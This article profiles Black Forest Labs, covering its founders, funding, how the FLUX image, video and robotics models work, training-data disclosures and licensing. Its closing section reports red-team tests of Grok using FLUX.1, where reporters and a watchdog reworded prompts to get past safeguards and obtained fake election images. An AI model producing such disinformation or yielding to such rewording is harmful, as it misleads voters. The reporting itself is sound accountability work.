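# Black Forest Labs: the company behind the FLUX image models

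## Who founded Black Forest Labs, and who pays for it?

Black Forest Labs is an artificial intelligence company that makes FLUX, a family of models that generate and edit images from written instructions. Since July 2026, FLUX models have also produced video and sound and served as a basis for controlling robots. The company is based in Freiburg, in south-west Germany, and has a second office in San Francisco. Robin Rombach, the chief executive, launched it on 1 August 2024 with Andreas Blattmann, Patrick Esser and seven other co-founders. Sixteen months later, investors valued it at $3.25 billion. People often use FLUX through other companies' products, such as Adobe's Photoshop.

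### From a university group to Stable Diffusion

Several of the founders knew each other from university. Rombach studied physics at Heidelberg until 2020 and went on to a doctorate in computer science there. Blattmann studied mechanical engineering at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. In 2021 Rombach moved with his research group to LMU Munich, where he and his future co-founders worked with Professor Björn Ommer, according to *From The Forest to The Stratosphere*, a profile by Germany's trade and investment agency, GTAI. That December Rombach, Blattmann, Esser, Ommer and Dominik Lorenz, another future co-founder, published *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Stable Diffusion, and later FLUX, build on the method in that paper.

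Diffusion models could already make good pictures by then, but training and running them took a lot of computing. Researchers train such a model by adding random noise to real images and having a neural network predict the noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time, guided by a written prompt, until a picture is left. Early versions worked directly on the pixels. Rombach and his co-authors pointed out that training a strong model this way often took hundreds of days of computing on a graphics processor. Making an image was also slow, because the network had to run again for every step.

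Their remedy was to shrink the image first. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 786,432 numbers in total. An encoder, a network trained beforehand, turns it into a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each. This grid, called the "latent", holds 16,384 numbers, 48 times fewer. Each position represents a patch of eight by eight pixels. The diffusion network learns to remove noise only from these small grids, not from the pixels. A new picture has no original to compress, so generation starts with a grid of random numbers, which the network cleans up step by step. The decoder runs only once, at the end, to turn the finished grid into pixels.

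The saving applies at every step, in training and in use, which let a small group compete with far richer laboratories. The saving in computing isn't exactly 48-fold, because it depends on how the network is built, and the decoder can only approximate any fine detail the encoder drops. The method is limited as a lasting advantage for one company, since GTAI notes that Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E 3, two of the rivals FLUX had to beat, use the same technique. The founders could still offer investors their experience in making it work.

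Stable Diffusion, which the researchers built with the British company Stability AI, came out in the summer of 2022. It had open weights, meaning that anyone could download the model's trained parameters and run it on their own machine. Many outside developers adapted it. In *Investing in Black Forest Labs*, Midha, Mascorro and colleagues (2024) reported that nine of the ten most downloaded image generators on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, were derived from Stable Diffusion. They were writing for Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm that was about to invest in the founders' next company, but a download ranking is easy to check.

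Rombach joined Stability AI and took part of the team along. There they worked on a larger image model, Stable Diffusion XL, on a video model, and on ways of making an image in very few steps. Others joined Stability AI by different routes, including Axel Sauer, who had written a doctorate in Tübingen on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator in which two networks train against each other. Sauer told the Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus* that this work grew into the technique that now makes Black Forest Labs' models fast.

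The group left Stability AI in the first months of 2024. A German news report from that August, heise's *Black Forest Labs*, dates the departure to the start of the year, while The Decoder's *Former Stable Diffusion developers launch Flux, a new image model challenging Midjourney* dates it to spring. They may not all have left at once.

### The launch and the company

When Black Forest Labs announced its plans on 1 August 2024, it had $31 million in funding and three versions of its first image model ready (Black Forest Labs, 2024). GTAI lists Frederic Boesel, Tim Dockhorn, Sumith Kulal, Jonas Müller and Harry Saini as co-founders alongside Rombach, Blattmann, Esser, Lorenz and Sauer. The company also named two advisers, Michael Ovitz and Matthias Bethge. Ovitz is an entertainment industry veteran who also invested, and Bethge is a professor and a pioneer of "neural style transfer", which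 redraws one image in the style of another. The film director Martin Scorsese later became an adviser and has publicly shown how he uses FLUX for storyboards. The Art Directors Guild, a Hollywood union, condemned him for it. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, lists such opposition among the risks to Black Forest Labs' film business in its profile *Black Forest Labs*.

The parent company is American and has a German subsidiary, an arrangement European start-ups often choose when they want money from American funds. Innolope's *Black Forest Labs Inc*, which summarises a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives Delaware as the state of incorporation and Freiburg as the base. The Wilmington in the company's legal notice is almost certainly the one in Delaware, though heise took it for the one in North Carolina. Rombach, Blattmann and Esser are executive officers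 and directors. The only other director in the filing is Anjney Midha, who is listed first in the byline of the Andreessen Horowitz announcement.

Sources disagree on where the head office is. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists it in San Francisco, GTAI lists it in Freiburg, and the company has written of "our HQs" in both places. Rombach's argument for Freiburg is that AI companies in Silicon Valley bid against each other for the same people, which drives up salaries and distracts everyone from the work. He says a team in the Black Forest can stay "super focused".

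The company has remained small. In early December 2025, Air Street Capital, an investor, wrote in Air Street Press' *Black Forest Labs raises $300M to power frontier visual intelligence* that the staff had grown from 15 to more than 40 in under a year. Partington (2025) put the number at 50 that month in *German AI startup Black Forest Labs raises $300m Series B*. GTAI gave a figure of 70 for spring 2026. The company had about 90 people by June and about 100 by the autumn.

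### Three rounds of funding

The company has announced three rounds of investment, two as they happened and one long afterwards. The amounts and valuations below come from Forge's *Black Forest Labs IPO*, which takes its valuations from the certificates that companies file when they issue new shares. Each valuation includes the money raised in that round. The names of the lead investors come from the company.

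| Round | Date | Raised | Valuation | Lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1 August 2024 | $30.9 million | $154 million | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Series A | 26 November 2024 | $126.7 million | $1.21 billion | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Series B | 1 December 2025 | $307.6 million | $3.25 billion | AMP and Salesforce Ventures |

On these figures, the seed investors bought a fifth of the company for $31 million. Less than four months later, the valuation was nearly eight times as high, and the Series A investors paid four times as much for about a tenth of the company. The share price rose from $15.00 in the seed round to $235.75 in the main part of the Series B.

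Black Forest Labs did not officially announce its Series A for a year. Rombach told the business newspaper Handelsblatt, as quoted by GTAI, that the team wanted to concentrate on building the company and its models. The company first disclosed the round when it announced its Series B, saying that Andreessen Horowitz had led the earlier round and the chipmaker Nvidia had taken part (Black Forest Labs, 2025). The announcement did not give the size of the Series A, but it put total funding at over $450 million. Subtracting the other two rounds leaves roughly $120 million, close to Forge's figure. The valuation also has some independent support. In September 2025, Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Black Forest Labs in Funding Talks at $4 Billion Value* (2025) described a possible $4 billion valuation as a quadrupling, which implies an earlier valuation of about $1 billion.

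The company did not reach the $4 billion valuation. Two weeks after that report, people close to the talks put it at $3.25 billion, and the round closed at that valuation in December. Rombach told Handelsblatt that the round was heavily oversubscribed, and that "more investors wanted to get involved than we could handle", as GTAI's *German Start-Up Joins AI Elite* quotes him. The round may have been oversubscribed at $3.25 billion even if investors were unwilling to pay more.

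Investors' descriptions of the company warrant some skepticism. In December 2025, Air Street wrote that the open FLUX models had more than 400 million downloads, while Black Forest Labs reported tens of millions on Hugging Face in a press release the same day. Air Street may have counted other sites too, but it gave no breakdown.

Black Forest Labs seems to have raised no new round since the Series B. A filing dated 3 June 2026, summarised by Innolope, reports $307,572,022 raised. This matches the Series B total on Forge, which lists the round in two parts of $270.41 million and $37.16 million. The filing therefore probably doesn't record new money, although companies normally file this form within 15 days of the first sale. It does leave room for almost $36 million more. As of 28 October 2026, Forge listed nothing after the Series B. The company kept one round quiet for a year and could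 do so again, although a new class of shares would normally appear in the certificates that Forge uses.

### Investors on both sides of the table

Midha was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz when the firm led the seed round, and he sits on Black Forest Labs' board. AMP, which co-led the Series B, was his new investment vehicle, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Image Generator Black Forest in Talks for $3.3 Billion Value* (2025), which still described him as a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. So one of the two lead investors in the round that set the $3.25 billion valuation had close ties to the company's earliest large shareholder, which gained on paper from a high price. This is no sign of anything improper, and insiders often lead later rounds in companies they know well. The valuation is better evidence of the company's worth because the other lead, Salesforce Ventures, was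 a new investor, according to Black Forest Labs' *Laying the Foundations for Visual Intelligence* (2025).

Some customers also bought shares. The Series B press release lists four partners that have built FLUX into their work: Adobe, Canva, Deutsche Telekom and Meta. All but Meta are also on its list of investors, Adobe through Adobe Ventures and Deutsche Telekom through its fund T.Capital. Nvidia, another shareholder, makes the kind of chips Black Forest Labs uses to train and run its models.

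Adobe has put FLUX into Photoshop and Deutsche Telekom uses it for marketing campaigns, so their investment arms could ask colleagues who work with the models every day before investing. Their decision to invest may therefore be a good sign about the models. But it also means that part of the company's income comes from its own shareholders, who have reasons to keep buying that ordinary customers lack. The company has not published a breakdown of sales by customer, so outsiders can't tell how large that part is.

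### Meta and the revenue estimates

Black Forest Labs' largest known contract is with Meta, the one partner that did not invest in it. Meta agreed to pay $35 million in the first year and $105 million in the second to use the company's technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Pay $140 Million to Use Black Forest Labs AI* (2025). The figures come from one anonymous source, and both companies declined to comment. Black Forest Labs has since publicly named Meta as a partner, which confirms the relationship but not the price.

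Every available figure for total revenue is an outside estimate. Sacra estimates annualised revenue (the income of a shorter period scaled up to twelve months) of $96 million as of August 2025. Particle News' *Black Forest Labs Raises $300 Million at $3.25 Billion Valuation* attributes the same figure to Handelsblatt and also reports an order backlog of $350 million. The figures may match only because they come from the same source. If the estimate is about right, the Series B investors valued the company at roughly 34 times its annual revenue.

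Sacra also estimates that the contracts with Meta, Adobe, Canva, Snap and other partners are worth about $300 million in total. Meta alone would then account for nearly half, and its second-year payment would be larger than Black Forest Labs' annualized revenue in August 2025. If the contract began when Bloomberg Law reported it, that second year started around September 2026. Meta's decision on whether to renew afterwards matters more to Black Forest Labs' income than any other publicly known decision.

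Black Forest Labs earns money in two ways. Some customers send requests to models that the company hosts and pay by use, from 1.4 cents an image for the smallest current model on Sacra's list. Others buy a licence to run a model on their own machines, often after their developers have tried a free download. Rombach told Fortune's reporter Lazarus (2026), in *The AI startup that has quietly become one of Europe's most valuable*, that the split was roughly half and half, though the company would not give her revenue figures. He also said that he did not want to be "too dependent on capital markets". Outsiders cannot tell how close the company is to that goal, because it has not published its costs either, and a good part of the Series B money is to go into more research and computing capacity.

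## How do the FLUX models work, and what are they trained on?

Like Stable Diffusion, the FLUX models make images in compressed form and decode them into pixels at the end. Black Forest Labs trains them differently, using flow matching, in which a network learns the direction that leads from an image to noise. Software then generates an image by starting from noise and following that direction in reverse.

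### From noise to image

Training starts with a compressed image, x, and a set of random numbers of the same size, e. The trainers pick a number t between 0 and 1 and mix the two:

z = (1 − t) · x + t · e

At t = 0 the mix z is the clean image x, and at t = 1 it is pure noise e. At t = 0.3 it is 70% image and 30% noise. As t rises, z moves in a straight line from x to e, so its direction is always e − x. The network receives z, t and the written prompt, and is trained to predict e − x. Its error is the squared distance between the prediction and the true value. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) gives this objective for one of the company's editing models. In the work behind FLUX 3, *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis* (Chefer, Esser and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula.

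To make a new picture, the software starts at t = 1 with only random numbers and works back to t = 0. At each step, the network predicts the direction towards noise, and the software moves z a short way in the opposite direction. With 50 equal steps, it subtracts a fiftieth of the prediction each time.

The line is straight, so one step would be enough if the network could predict which picture lies at the other end. It can't do this from pure noise, which is compatible with every picture that fits the prompt. The prediction with the smallest squared error is then an average over all those pictures, which decodes to a blur. After a few steps, z is compatible with fewer pictures, so the predictions become more specific.

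Batifol and colleagues say an image usually takes 50 to 250 runs of the network, which makes a hosted service slow and expensive. The company reduces that number through distillation, training a copy of the model to produce a good picture in far fewer runs. During this training, a second network learns to tell the copy's pictures from the original model's, and the copy learns to make pictures that the second network can't tell apart from the original's. This technique grew out of Axel Sauer's doctoral work.

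Distillation makes FLUX 3 Image Klein, a small model that the company released in October 2026 both with and without distillation, about three times as fast. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the undistilled version takes 50 steps and 1.7 seconds per image on Nvidia's GB300, a data-centre chip, while the distilled version takes 16 steps and 0.55 seconds. The time falls almost exactly in proportion to the number of steps. However, Batifol and colleagues found that distillation can leave visible flaws in a picture.

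### FLUX.1, Kontext and FLUX.2

FLUX.1, released in August 2024, has 12 billion parameters. Its encoder keeps sixteen numbers for each position in the compressed image, while Stable Diffusion's kept four, so it loses less fine detail. Batifol and colleagues compressed and restored 4,096 test images with each encoder. On a measure of visible difference from the original, the FLUX encoder scored 0.33 and Stable Diffusion's scored 0.95.

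The network is a transformer, the design also used in large language models. It treats pieces of the image and the prompt as "tokens" in one sequence, and every token can draw on information from all the others. The first layers use separate weights for image and text, and the 38 layers after that use the same weights for both.

Kontext, released in May 2025, is a single model that both generates and edits images. A user supplies a photograph and an instruction, such as moving the woman in it to a street in Freiburg, and the model produces a new image in which she is still recognisable. To do this, Batifol and colleagues appended the tokens of the existing image to those of the new one and gave them a different position label so that the network could tell the two apart. They then continued training FLUX.1 on millions of pairs of related images. The original photograph stays available at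 every step of generation, so the network can carry over a face instead of inventing a similar one.

Black Forest Labs tested how well Kontext preserves a person's likeness by running a face-recognition network on pictures before and after a series of edits. The face changed more slowly with Kontext than with OpenAI's gpt-image-1 or Runway's Gen-4. The company also had people compare results on 1,026 editing tasks built from 108 images. Kontext came first for local edits, for changing text and for keeping characters consistent. It came second to gpt-image-1 for edits to the whole image and second to Runway for copying a style. The company ran these tests itself, but it also published failures. In one, the instruction was to move a cup of coffee to the left, and the model added milk foam. In another, six edits in a row left visible flaws.

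FLUX.2 followed in November 2025. Its open-weight model has 32 billion parameters, and Black Forest Labs paired it with a vision-language model from the French company Mistral. The Mistral model, which can process both pictures and text, interprets the prompt and supplies general knowledge about the things mentioned in it, while the flow model makes the picture.

### Why FLUX 3 spent its training on video

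Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 in July 2026. It trained the model on images, video and sound together, which required a change to the training method. A plain flow-matching model can often remove noise from one patch of an image using only the neighbouring patches, so training does little to teach it what the picture shows. Other researchers had dealt with this by training the model to match the internal features of a separate image-recognition network. Chefer and colleagues found that this works for images but that most such networks make video and audio generation worse.

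Their alternative, Self-Flow, needs no outside network. During training, they add more noise to some parts of an image than to others and give the result to the model. A slowly updated copy of the model gets the same image with the lower noise level throughout. The model being trained must predict both e − x, as before, and the copy's internal features. To predict those features, it has to use the less noisy parts of the image to infer what is in the noisier ones.

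In text-to-image training experiments on models with about 625 million parameters, Self-Flow reached the same quality about 2.8 times faster than the leading method that uses an outside network. It also ended with a better score on a standard measure of realism, 3.61 against 3.92, where lower is better. The company used the same approach for FLUX 3 with far more data and computing power, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026). FLUX 3 can generate up to 20 seconds of video with matching sound in one go, from text, images or other video.

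Predicting video took more than 95% of the compute used in training. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 x mimic* (2026) offers two explanations. One is that video has far more tokens than audio, which makes up less than 0.5% of the tokens in a 720p video with sound, and the network has to process them all. That alone would probably explain most of video's share. The other is that video is harder to get right, because a clip looks wrong if an object seems weightless or moves before anything touches it. On this view, a model that makes convincing video has had to learn something about how the physical world behaves.

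The company tested part of this idea by adding robot movements to the training. If the model already represents physical events, learning to predict movements shouldn't permanently reduce the quality of its video. Human ratings of the video fell by up to 10% at first, then returned to their original level after 3,500 training steps. This is encouraging, but a large network with spare capacity might recover similarly without knowing much physics. A better test is whether the knowledge is useful to a robot.

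### FLUX-mimic

mimic robotics, a Zurich company that builds robots for factories, had early access to FLUX 3. Together the two companies built FLUX-mimic, which controls a robot arm. The robot's camera images go into FLUX 3, which starts to predict how the scene will develop. A much smaller network, the action decoder, reads the model's internal features partway through that prediction and turns them into a short series of movements. The system never produces the video itself. It needs only one run of the large network for each series, so it can react in 101 milliseconds on a single high-end consumer graphics card, according to Air Street Press' *FLUX 3*.

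This approach comes from an earlier system called mimic-video. Most robot models of this type start from a network trained on still images and text, so they have to learn how things move from recordings of a person steering the robot through a task. These recordings are slow and expensive to make. In the mimic-video paper, Pai, Achenbach and colleagues reported that a robot model built on a video model needed only a tenth as much robot data to perform as well.

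mimic tested a preview version of FLUX-mimic on a real robot that had to sort soft parts into a kit. It succeeded in 95% of attempts without extra training for that task. π0.5, a well-known robot model that mimic had adapted using the same data, managed 55%. A third system, with heavy training on this one task, reached 70%.

A second experiment gives more direct evidence of what FLUX 3 had learned from video. mimic froze the large network, so that robot data could change only the action decoder. FLUX-mimic remained competitive, but π0.5 never completed the task under the same restriction. Much of the useful information must therefore have been in FLUX 3 before it saw this robot's data. Some of it may have come from footage of people and robots handling objects rather than from ordinary film, since such footage made up hundreds of thousands of the tens of millions of hours of training video.

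The results come from mimic, and Air Street, which reported them, is an investor in Black Forest Labs. Its article doesn't give the number of attempts, so the gap between 95% and 70% is hard to judge. Audi's Production Lab has tried the system on real tasks such as fitting electronic parts into tight holders and handling seals and cables. Christoph Schneider of the lab said the robots had done work that would have been "simply impossible with conventional robotics". All About Industries' *ETH Spin-Off Brings AI-Assisted Fine Motor Skills to Audi Production*, which draws on a press release, also quotes him. His statement is useful support from a customer, but neither article reports a success rate for the work at Audi.

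### How good are the models?

Companies usually compare image and video models by showing people two results for the same prompt and asking which they prefer. The Elo system, borrowed from chess, turns these votes into one score per model. If one model scores d points higher than another, people are expected to choose it in a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons.

FLUX 3 Image Klein, for example, scored 91 points higher than its predecessor at making images from text, even though it is 38% smaller (5.6 billion parameters, down from 9 billion). By the formula, people should prefer the new model about 63% of the time. For editing, the gain was 70 points, so people should prefer it about 60% of the time.

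In July, Black Forest Labs published preliminary results comparing ten-second FLUX 3 clips with those of its rivals. The last column below uses the formula in reverse to convert these results into Elo points.

| Rival | Share preferring FLUX 3 | Equivalent Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| Luma Ray 3.2 | 93% | 449 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 77% | 210 |
| Grok Imagine Video | up to 69% | up to 139 |
| Kling v3 Pro | 60% | 70 |
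| Happy Horse v1 | 59% | 63 |
| Happy Horse 1.1 | 57% | 49 |
| Seedance 2.0 and Gemini Omni Flash | 52% | 14 |

Against the last two, FLUX 3 was close to level. A 52% share could easily be chance unless the company collected several thousand votes.

All these figures come from Black Forest Labs, which also chose the models to compare. For example, Klein came first in every category of the company's internal comparison, but the only closed models included were Ideogram V4.5 and the company's own FLUX.2 [pro], with none from Google or OpenAI. The speed comparison also favoured Klein somewhat, because the company timed Klein on its own servers and the other models from the user's end, which adds network delays.

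When FLUX.1 launched, *Out of the Black Forest*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that the model beat Midjourney v6.0 and DALL·E 3 HD in Black Forest Labs' internal tests.

On 3 December 2026, Black Forest Labs presented its latest model, FLUX 3.1 Image, using an Elo ranking run by Artificial Analysis, an outside firm that tests AI models. The company's *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) reports that the new model ranks 14 places above FLUX 3 Image and scores higher than Google's Nano Banana 2.1. This is better evidence than an internal test, even though the company itself reported the result. It also means that FLUX 3 Image ranked fifteenth at best, which no one would have expected from the company's own comparisons.

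Black Forest Labs promotes FLUX 3.1 Image mainly for its speed, advertising generating and editing "in 3 seconds". Its own charts show 2.7 to 3.2 seconds for a new one-megapixel image, depending on the mode, and 4.0 to 4.5 seconds for an edit. Users can also brush over the part of a picture they want to change, and the model leaves the rest as it was.

### What Black Forest Labs discloses about its data

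The European Union's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the training data for each general-purpose model, using a form from the European Commission. Black Forest Labs' summary for FLUX 3 is the *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). Companies are supposed to complete the form before the model goes on the European market. Black Forest Labs gives 16 July as the market date, but version 1.0 of the form is dated 1 August.

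The form asks for broad ranges. Black Forest Labs reports more than a billion images, more than a million hours of video, and between 10,000 and a million hours of separate audio. The data came from several kinds of source:

- public datasets, of which the company names one, Egocentric-100K
- images, video and audio under commercial licences
- other private collections of text, images and video, under confidential agreements
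- prompts and images from people using FLUX through its programming interface, unless they opted out
- pictures and video made by earlier FLUX models.

The company had to list any public dataset that made up more than 3% of the public data of its type, and it listed none. Taken literally, that means it used at least 34 public datasets each for text, images and video. It also used earlier models' output, so the data behind FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, which this form doesn't cover, indirectly influenced FLUX 3.

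Black Forest Labs answered "no" when asked whether it, or anyone acting for it, had used crawlers, which are programs that automatically collect material from websites. But the question didn't cover public datasets that others compiled. Those datasets and the private collections may well consist of scraped material. The company also says it consults a US government list of piracy sites when deciding which websites' data to exclude, which suggests that some of the data it acquires comes from the web.

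In the same form, the company says it has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories to this voluntary code promise, among other things, to respect copyright holders' decisions to opt their work out of data mining. When asked how it does this, Black Forest Labs replied only that its suppliers, which it doesn't name, take "a variety of measures to comply with applicable laws".

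The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, graded the form three days after the date on it. Its assessment, *FLUX.3* (2026), gave the form a B for transparency (76.16%) and a C for usefulness (59.42%). The researchers gave full marks to the section on public datasets but wanted more detail on the private ones. The section that includes the answer about copyright reservations scored 21.74% for usefulness. The grades measure how well the company filled in the form, not whether it had the right to use the data.

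California law also requires disclosure of the sources or owners of training datasets and of whether the datasets contain copyrighted material. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), last revised in June, is three short paragraphs long. It refers to "data privately acquired from third parties" without naming them, and it doesn't mention copyright.

### The dispute with artists

Martin Scorsese's work as an adviser to Black Forest Labs made training data an issue in Hollywood. He had said in a promotional video that making storyboards with AI meant "less wear and tear on the crew". The Art Directors Guild, whose members include storyboard artists, responded that such tools depend on copyrighted work, "likely scraped from the internet without consent, credit, compensation or transparency". TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support* quotes the statement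 and reports, citing the New York Times, that Scorsese met the company through an investment firm his manager co-founded.

The guild qualified its charge with "likely", and nothing Black Forest Labs has published since then confirms or refutes it. Some of the data is licensed, so the company did pay for part of it. The complaint about transparency is much easier to support, because an artist can't learn from either disclosure whether a particular work was used. Full licensing wouldn't settle everything for the guild, which also objected to the idea that software could replace its members' contribution to a film. Scorsese, however, described the pictures as a way to show his designers and cinematographer what he had in mind.

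There seems to be no copyright suit against Black Forest Labs so far, although Stability AI has faced several over Stable Diffusion. A German case may affect the chances of one. It concerns LAION, a non-profit whose image collection the makers of Stable Diffusion used for training. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker*, the court held that Europe's exceptions for data mining also apply to training AI. Copyright holders can opt out, but only in a form that machines can read and act on, and they must prove that they did. The plaintiff has appealed to Germany's Federal Supreme Court. If the ruling stands, artists who want to sue in Germany will need that proof, and they will first have to find out that their work is in the data.

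## On what terms can others use FLUX, and what happened when Grok did?

Black Forest Labs lets anyone download some FLUX models and offers others only through its own servers or under a contract. A business can build a product on some of the downloadable models without paying or asking permission, but it needs a licence for the rest.

| Terms | Models | What a business has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | FLUX.1 schnell, FLUX.2 klein 4B | Keep the licence and notices with any copies; no fee |
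| Non-commercial licences | FLUX.1 dev, FLUX.1 Kontext dev, FLUX.1 Krea dev, FLUX.2 dev, FLUX.2 klein 9B | Buy a licence to run them commercially |
| FLUX Kommunity License | FLUX 3 Image Klein | Probably buy a licence, as explained below |
| Closed | The pro models, FLUX.2 flex and max, FLUX 3 Image, FLUX 3.1 Image, FLUX 3 Video | Pay by use, or sign a contract for the weights |

### What the licences allow

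Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source software licence that lets anyone use, change and sell what it covers, provided that copies include the licence text and any existing notices. In *Can I use the API for a commercial application?* (2026), Black Forest Labs describes FLUX.2 klein 4B as "fully open, no restrictions", which is true for most practical purposes. The permission is also permanent, so a company that downloaded FLUX.1 schnell in August 2024 can keep running it even if Black Forest Labs objects to the company's product.

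The dev models have much tighter terms. Black Forest Labs offered the first of them for "non-commercial and non-production use", according to the text preserved in ScanCode LicenseDB's *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License*. A company could try the model but not use it to serve customers. The restriction doesn't cover the paired encoder and decoder, which Black Forest Labs released under Apache 2.0.

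People may share copies and modified versions of Black Forest Labs' non-commercial models. The *FLUX Non-Commercial License*, which covers FLUX.2 klein 9B, requires them to include the licence and prominently display a notice naming the company. Black Forest Labs, not the person who shared the copy, grants each recipient the right to use it. The company can therefore hold any user it can find to the terms, however many times others have modified and re-uploaded the model.

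A business that wants to run such a model for profit can buy a licence online. In September 2025 the price was $999 a month for up to 100,000 images and one cent for each image after that, according to Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing* (2025). A business that makes 500,000 images in a month therefore pays $4,999, or about a cent each, while one that makes 10,000 pays about ten cents each. Those expecting to make more than a million a month have to talk to the sales team, according to Black Forest Labs' *Self-Serve Dev License*.

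Running a model on your own hardware doesn't seem to save much money at these rates. Black Forest Labs charges from 0.9 cents per image for the hosted version of FLUX 3 Image Klein, hardware included. The comparison is rough, because the two prices are a year apart and apply to different models, but it suggests that many licence buyers have other reasons, such as keeping their pictures in-house or fine-tuning the model on their own products.

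Fine-tuning also ties the customer to the supplier. Under Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms*, a customer whose licence ends must delete the model and all "Derivatives", so a retailer that has spent a year adapting FLUX to its catalogue would have to delete the adapted model too. Customers must also report their usage, such as the number of images they make, and Black Forest Labs may require them to install software that tracks it.

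The Kommunity licence is the newest of the four arrangements. Le Fil IA's *Black Forest Labs lance FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes it as non-commercial and reports that it also covers FLUX 3 Action, the company's open-weight model for controlling robots. Le Fil IA is a French news site whose articles AI agents write and publish without a human reading them first, so its account needs other support. There is some, because Black Forest Labs sells commercial licences to businesses that want to run Klein on their own machines. A business building a product on the downloaded model should therefore expect to pay. Some AI companies exempt small businesses in licences of this kind, and Black Forest Labs may too.

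The weights of the closed models aren't available to the public. Most customers use these models through Black Forest Labs' programming interface, where the price of an image includes the right to use it commercially. A one-megapixel image from FLUX 3.1 Image costs 1.5 cents in fast mode and 3 cents in quality mode. Companies can also license the weights of even the strongest models, fine-tune them with help from Black Forest Labs' engineers and run the result on their own infrastructure, outside Black Forest Labs' control.

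### Open releases as a way to find customers

Within two months of its launch, the company was offering its models on three sets of terms. Willison (2024), in *Announcing FLUX1.1 [pro] and the BFL API*, noted that the fastest model was under Apache 2.0, the next one up was free for non-commercial use only, and the pro models were closed. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, called this "a potentially workable business model".

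Black Forest Labs has kept to it, but it now gives away less under Apache 2.0, its most generous licence. FLUX.1 schnell, which was released under that licence, had 12 billion parameters. When FLUX.2 klein came out in January 2026, only the 4-billion-parameter version was under Apache 2.0, while the 9-billion-parameter version was under the non-commercial licence. Black Forest Labs has so far released no FLUX 3 models under Apache 2.0. The newer models are better for their size, so users of the free versions haven't necessarily lost quality.

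The wait for better open weights is fairly short. In the company's own tests, the open model FLUX 3 Image Klein beat the closed FLUX.2 pro less than eleven months after FLUX.2 came out. Seven weeks later, Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3.1 Image and kept it closed. People who rely on the open weights are probably about a year behind the company's paying customers.

FLUX 3 Action is an exception to this pattern. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) presents the model as the new leader on RoboLab-120, a public ranking based on 120 simulated robot tasks, and offers its weights for download. The model succeeded in 42.9% of attempts, against 36.8% for Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Nano. In a blind test on a real robot arm, which Le Fil IA also reports, the two were nearly level, with 28 and 27 successes in 30 attempts. By 23 October FLUX 3 Action had fallen to second place on the ranking, according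 to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). Black Forest Labs is new to robotics, so it probably has little robotics income to protect and much to gain from attention.

Blattmann has described open releases as a way to find customers. A developer can try a model without asking anyone for a budget, and the employer needs a licence only once the experiment becomes a product. Outsiders also help make the models easier to adopt, at comparatively little cost to Black Forest Labs. When Klein came out, several widely used image-generation programs already supported it, and Nvidia had published recipes for fine-tuning it.

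Rombach said that about half the company's income comes from licences for self-hosting. That fits this account, but it doesn't show how many buyers started with a free download. A few large customers could provide much of that half, and they might have bought licences even if there had been no free download.

Releasing weights also falls well short of what many people mean by open source. The European Open Source AI Index, which the Dutch Research Council supports, examined FLUX.2 dev in *FLUX* (2026) and found no list of training data, no training code and no information about the hardware. Hugging Face users must meet the company's conditions before downloading the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, hasn't approved the licence. The index also found no research paper on FLUX.2, only a blog post, although Black Forest Labs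 has published papers on Kontext and Self-Flow. FLUX.2 klein 4B would pass the test on licensing because it uses Apache 2.0, but that licence doesn't require a company to disclose its training data.

### FLUX.1 in Grok

In August 2024, about two weeks after Black Forest Labs launched, Elon Musk's company xAI added FLUX.1 to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The American presidential election was less than three months away. Users quickly made fake pictures of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, and some passed a million views on X, Business Insider India reported. Many were obvious jokes, such as the two candidates kissing, but others were more plausible.

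Reporters began testing Grok's limits at once. The Verge got pictures of politicians and celebrities that other services would have blocked, and was refused only when it explicitly asked for a naked woman. NPR asked for a picture of people stuffing a ballot drop box, and Grok made one. ChatGPT Plus refused the same prompt, saying it couldn't create an image that might promote election fraud, according to Michigan Public (2024), which carried NPR's story. Grok's pictures still had some signs of AI, but one interviewee pointed out that anyone could remove them with graphic design tools before posting.

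The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, tested Grok more systematically, using 60 prompts for misleading pictures about the election, including Trump in a hospital bed and a brawl inside a polling place. According to The Independent's *X’s AI tool Grok lacks effective guardrails preventing election disinformation*, the researchers started each test with a straightforward request, then tried to reword it to get round any safeguards. Grok rejected none of the 60. If it had refused even one such prompt in twenty, at random, the chance of seeing no refusals in 60 would have been less than 5%.

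Other image generators also fell far short of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's standards. Earlier in 2024, the group tried 40 election prompts on each of Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. Its *Fake Image Factories* reports that the services produced election disinformation in 41% of the 160 tests. That figure counts misleading pictures, while Grok's 100% counts missing refusals, so the gap between them shows less than it seems to. Still, the other services blocked or deflected many of the requests, while Grok blocked none.

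Grok was less consistent in a later test by Shah, writing for the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts. It produced a picture of Trump in a communist uniform, but results varied from one attempt to the next. Someone may have added restrictions by then that worked only some of the time.

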